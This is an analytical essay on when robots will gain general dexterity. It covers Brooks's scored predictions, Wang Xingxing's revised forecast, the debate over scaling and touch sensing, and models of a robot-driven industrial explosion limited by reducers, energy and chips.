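Brooks has published dated forecasts since January 2018 and scores them every year. In mid-2026, he reviewed the ones about robots in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot in use would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry a package from a van to inside the front door. He has already marked both predictions as correct, and he writes that nobody has solidly demonstrated even one of the care tasks.

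Brooks's past forecasts were of the form "no earlier than", so they stay correct even if the robot is never built. His record is therefore good evidence that he can recognize hype, but weaker evidence that he can tell when a breakthrough will come. His forecast for dexterous hands is a better test because it gives both an early and a late date. He expects them to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040.

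Brooks also expected that no laboratory robot would be able to get around almost any American home before 2026. He thinks even his later dates for products may be too early, because companies film their humanoids in tidy sets with wide walkways. Figure's September test in 30 rented homes partly addresses that complaint, but it scored three chores, not the ability to cope with stairs and clutter.

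Optimists have missed dates too. In January 2025 Elon Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year and put them to useful work. Fortune later reported that Tesla had shipped a few hundred at most.

It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast has come true. Brooks recalls that in 2018 a driverless taxi meant one that needed no human help. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but they sometimes send requests for guidance to remote staff. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that they helped block intersections. Household robots could cause the same confusion, since several companies plan to have operators take over when a robot gets stuck. A forecast for a "fully autonomous" housekeeper needs to specify how often someone may step in.

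### Wang Xingxing changes his mind

In August 2026, Wang said the breakthrough in robot intelligence was two to ten years away. Unitree then tried GPT-6 Astra, which, without further training, had a robot find colors on a palette, change paints and clean its brushes. In October, according to 数智前线, Wang said that robots might be able to tidy a room on command by the end of the year or in 2027. He also said that GPT-7, which he expects next year, might solve the whole problem of robot intelligence, and that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough.

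Tidying a room is a smaller achievement than a general breakthrough, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable. The remark about GPT-7 can be compared directly with the range Wang had given two months earlier, and it puts a possible breakthrough in 2027, before that range begins.

The evidence was weak for such a large revision. A painting robot can pause between strokes without spoiling anything, and even GPT-6.2 Astra failed most of XDOF's real-robot tests. But Figure's robot already completes three chores in unfamiliar homes a little over half the time, so a robot that sometimes tidies a room by the end of 2027 seems likely. A robot that people would trust to do it every day by then is much less certain, and Wang didn't give a success rate.

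### What separates early dates from late ones

The date depends most on whether scaling continues. In the date formula, changing the scaling exponent from 0.5 to 0.1 lengthens the wait from 4.4 years to 22. Counting from the end of 2026, that moves the date from 2031 to 2048, a range that covers most of the dates in the table. Levine thinks the remaining problems need no profoundly new ideas, though he says combining the existing ones may be just as hard. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, more of it won't help much.

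That is partly a dispute about touch. Levine expects smarter models to get by with cheaper hardware, because a robot that can see its errors doesn't need very precise motors. He considers it an open question how many fingers a robot needs. In a Tsinghua University test reported by 数智前线, researchers gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it readings from touch sensors as pictures. Its average success rate on a set of contact tasks rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and its success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. The results support part of each view, because touch clearly helped, as Brooks would expect, but the model could use it without a large touch dataset. If that holds more widely, the need for good sensors on every robot may delay dexterity more than the need for new recordings.

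Forecasters also disagree about whether robots will learn much from paid work. In September 2025 Levine hoped that useful robots would start improving from their own experience within one or two years. Patel objected that self-driving cars took well over a decade to get from demonstrations to service. Levine replied that perception had improved enormously since 2009, and that household mistakes are easier to learn from. A child can practice washing dishes without constant supervision, but can't safely practice driving that way. Standard Bots and others already have robots doing paid work, so the start Levine hoped for has arguably happened. But Vedder's doubt remains, because nobody has yet shown that such work makes robots more general.

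Finally, general AI models may take over robotics. An investor told 数智前线 about a poll of more than 100 researchers at the IROS robotics conference in the fall of 2026. About a third agreed that robotics research was over, while the largest group saw large models as tools. Chen Boyuan, founder of the Chinese company 逆矩阵科技, is doubtful because the model he tried could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup with a gripper. If the third who agreed are right, the date depends mostly on a few AI laboratories, and forecasts based on robot data give dates that are too late.

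### When robots build robot factories

The date of general dexterity matters beyond housework because robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories and robots together can reproduce themselves about once a year. Much later, very small machines might reproduce in days or weeks.

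Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tests the second stage against official US statistics on what each industry buys from every other. Steel requires ore and electricity, machinery requires steel, and factories require both. If robots replaced all labor and the economy reinvested everything it made, its growth would depend only on how fast this equipment could produce more of itself. In his more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the central growth rate, g, is 0.788 per year with factories running at emergency levels. The doubling time is

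ln(2)/g = 0.693/0.788 = 0.88 years

or between ten and eleven months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

This calculation assumes dexterity rather than predicting it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that crude hands may be enough. Amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch, and a tool can be bolted to a robot arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it. Astra's results are a reason for caution, because Astra understands many tasks that it can't physically complete.

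Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), online makes a broader objection that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Brooks thinks a technology needs decades of deployment to reshape the world's economy. Binder thinks slow adoption might delay the growth by a few years but wouldn't stop it. He expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains.

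### How much dexterity is enough?

Slow robots would reduce this kind of growth surprisingly little. A robot working at a tenth of human speed is roughly equivalent to one that costs ten times as much, because it takes ten of them to replace a worker. When *Part 1* makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years with factories running at today's levels. This comparison ignores that slow robots would also leave other machines idle. Tasks that robots can't do at all would limit growth much more, because people have to do them and the number of people can't double every year.

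Even so, partial dexterity could greatly increase production. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. The table applies the same reasoning to hand work, assuming that half of all work is physical and that AI already does the other half.

| Share of physical work robots can do | Share of all work left to people | Growth in output before labor runs short |
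|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 times |
| 50% | 25% | 4 times |
| 80% | 10% | 10 times |
| 90% | 5% | 20 times |

The top row describes people directed by AI. For example, former office workers could wire buildings or assemble machines while an AI watched through a camera and told them what to do next. The additional workers alone would double output, so reaching Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase would also require each worker to produce about five times as much. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that anyone can learn any remaining job and is willing to do it.

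In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. To measure progress before then, Cotra suggests tracking how many people a population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need expertise or can simply follow instructions.

### What a five-year delay would change

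Growth of this kind needs AI that can run factories and robots that can do enough of the manual work. Suppose it begins three years after the later of the two arrives, to allow time to build the first robots and plants. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| AI can run factories | Robots are dexterous enough | Growth begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2035 | 2030 | 2038 |
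| 2035 | 2035 | 2038 |

A five-year delay in dexterity delays growth by five years if dexterity is the last capability to arrive, but has no effect if AI management was going to arrive five years after dexterity's original date anyway. Once output doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years.

The build-up could be shorter if manufacturers had already expanded. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere, though an existing American car plant can be converted in six to ten months.

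Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run, so people could build the first wave without help from robots. The tightest limit on production is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in this design uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids.

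Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and double again by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If it kept doubling every two years, a dexterity breakthrough at the end of 2032 would start with nearly six times the reducer supply available at the end of 2027. Reaching 10 million humanoids a year might then take one or two years instead of three, so a five-year delay in dexterity would delay that level of production by three or four years. If suppliers stopped expanding because clumsy robots didn't sell, production would be delayed by the full five years.

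These limits also rule out one of the boldest sales forecasts. Brooks quotes a company head who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. If world production grew smoothly to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, factories would have made only about 7.5 million since the end of 2027.

### When energy and chips become the limit

After the first wave of robots, other industries would have to catch up. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that the US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to switch to rapid growth immediately. Electricity generation is especially slow to expand because power plants require so much capital. In Binder's model, it takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

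The robots would use little of that power. At about one kilowatt each, 10 million would draw 10 gigawatts, and most of the new demand would come from the plants and smelters around them. If output grew no faster than electricity, it would take six years to quadruple. According to the table on partial dexterity, robots that could do half of all physical work would be enough for those six years. Robots could become able to do the other half much later without slowing growth, because energy would be the limit in the meantime.

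Chip supply could also be a constraint. *Part 1* assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, and some commenters object that chip factories are too complex to expand so quickly. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. His reply depends on robots running on efficient models. At the price Toloka paid, an hour of moving objects with Astra would cost $1,800, or 60 times the $30 hourly wage Binder uses for comparison. Prices will fall, but a robot economy run by models that expensive would need far more computing than his central case allows.

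The kind of hand also affects hardware supply. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand. If the industry adopted hands that complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, and makers of small gears might not be able to produce enough. A breakthrough that worked with simple grippers could therefore spread much faster than one that required human-like fingers.
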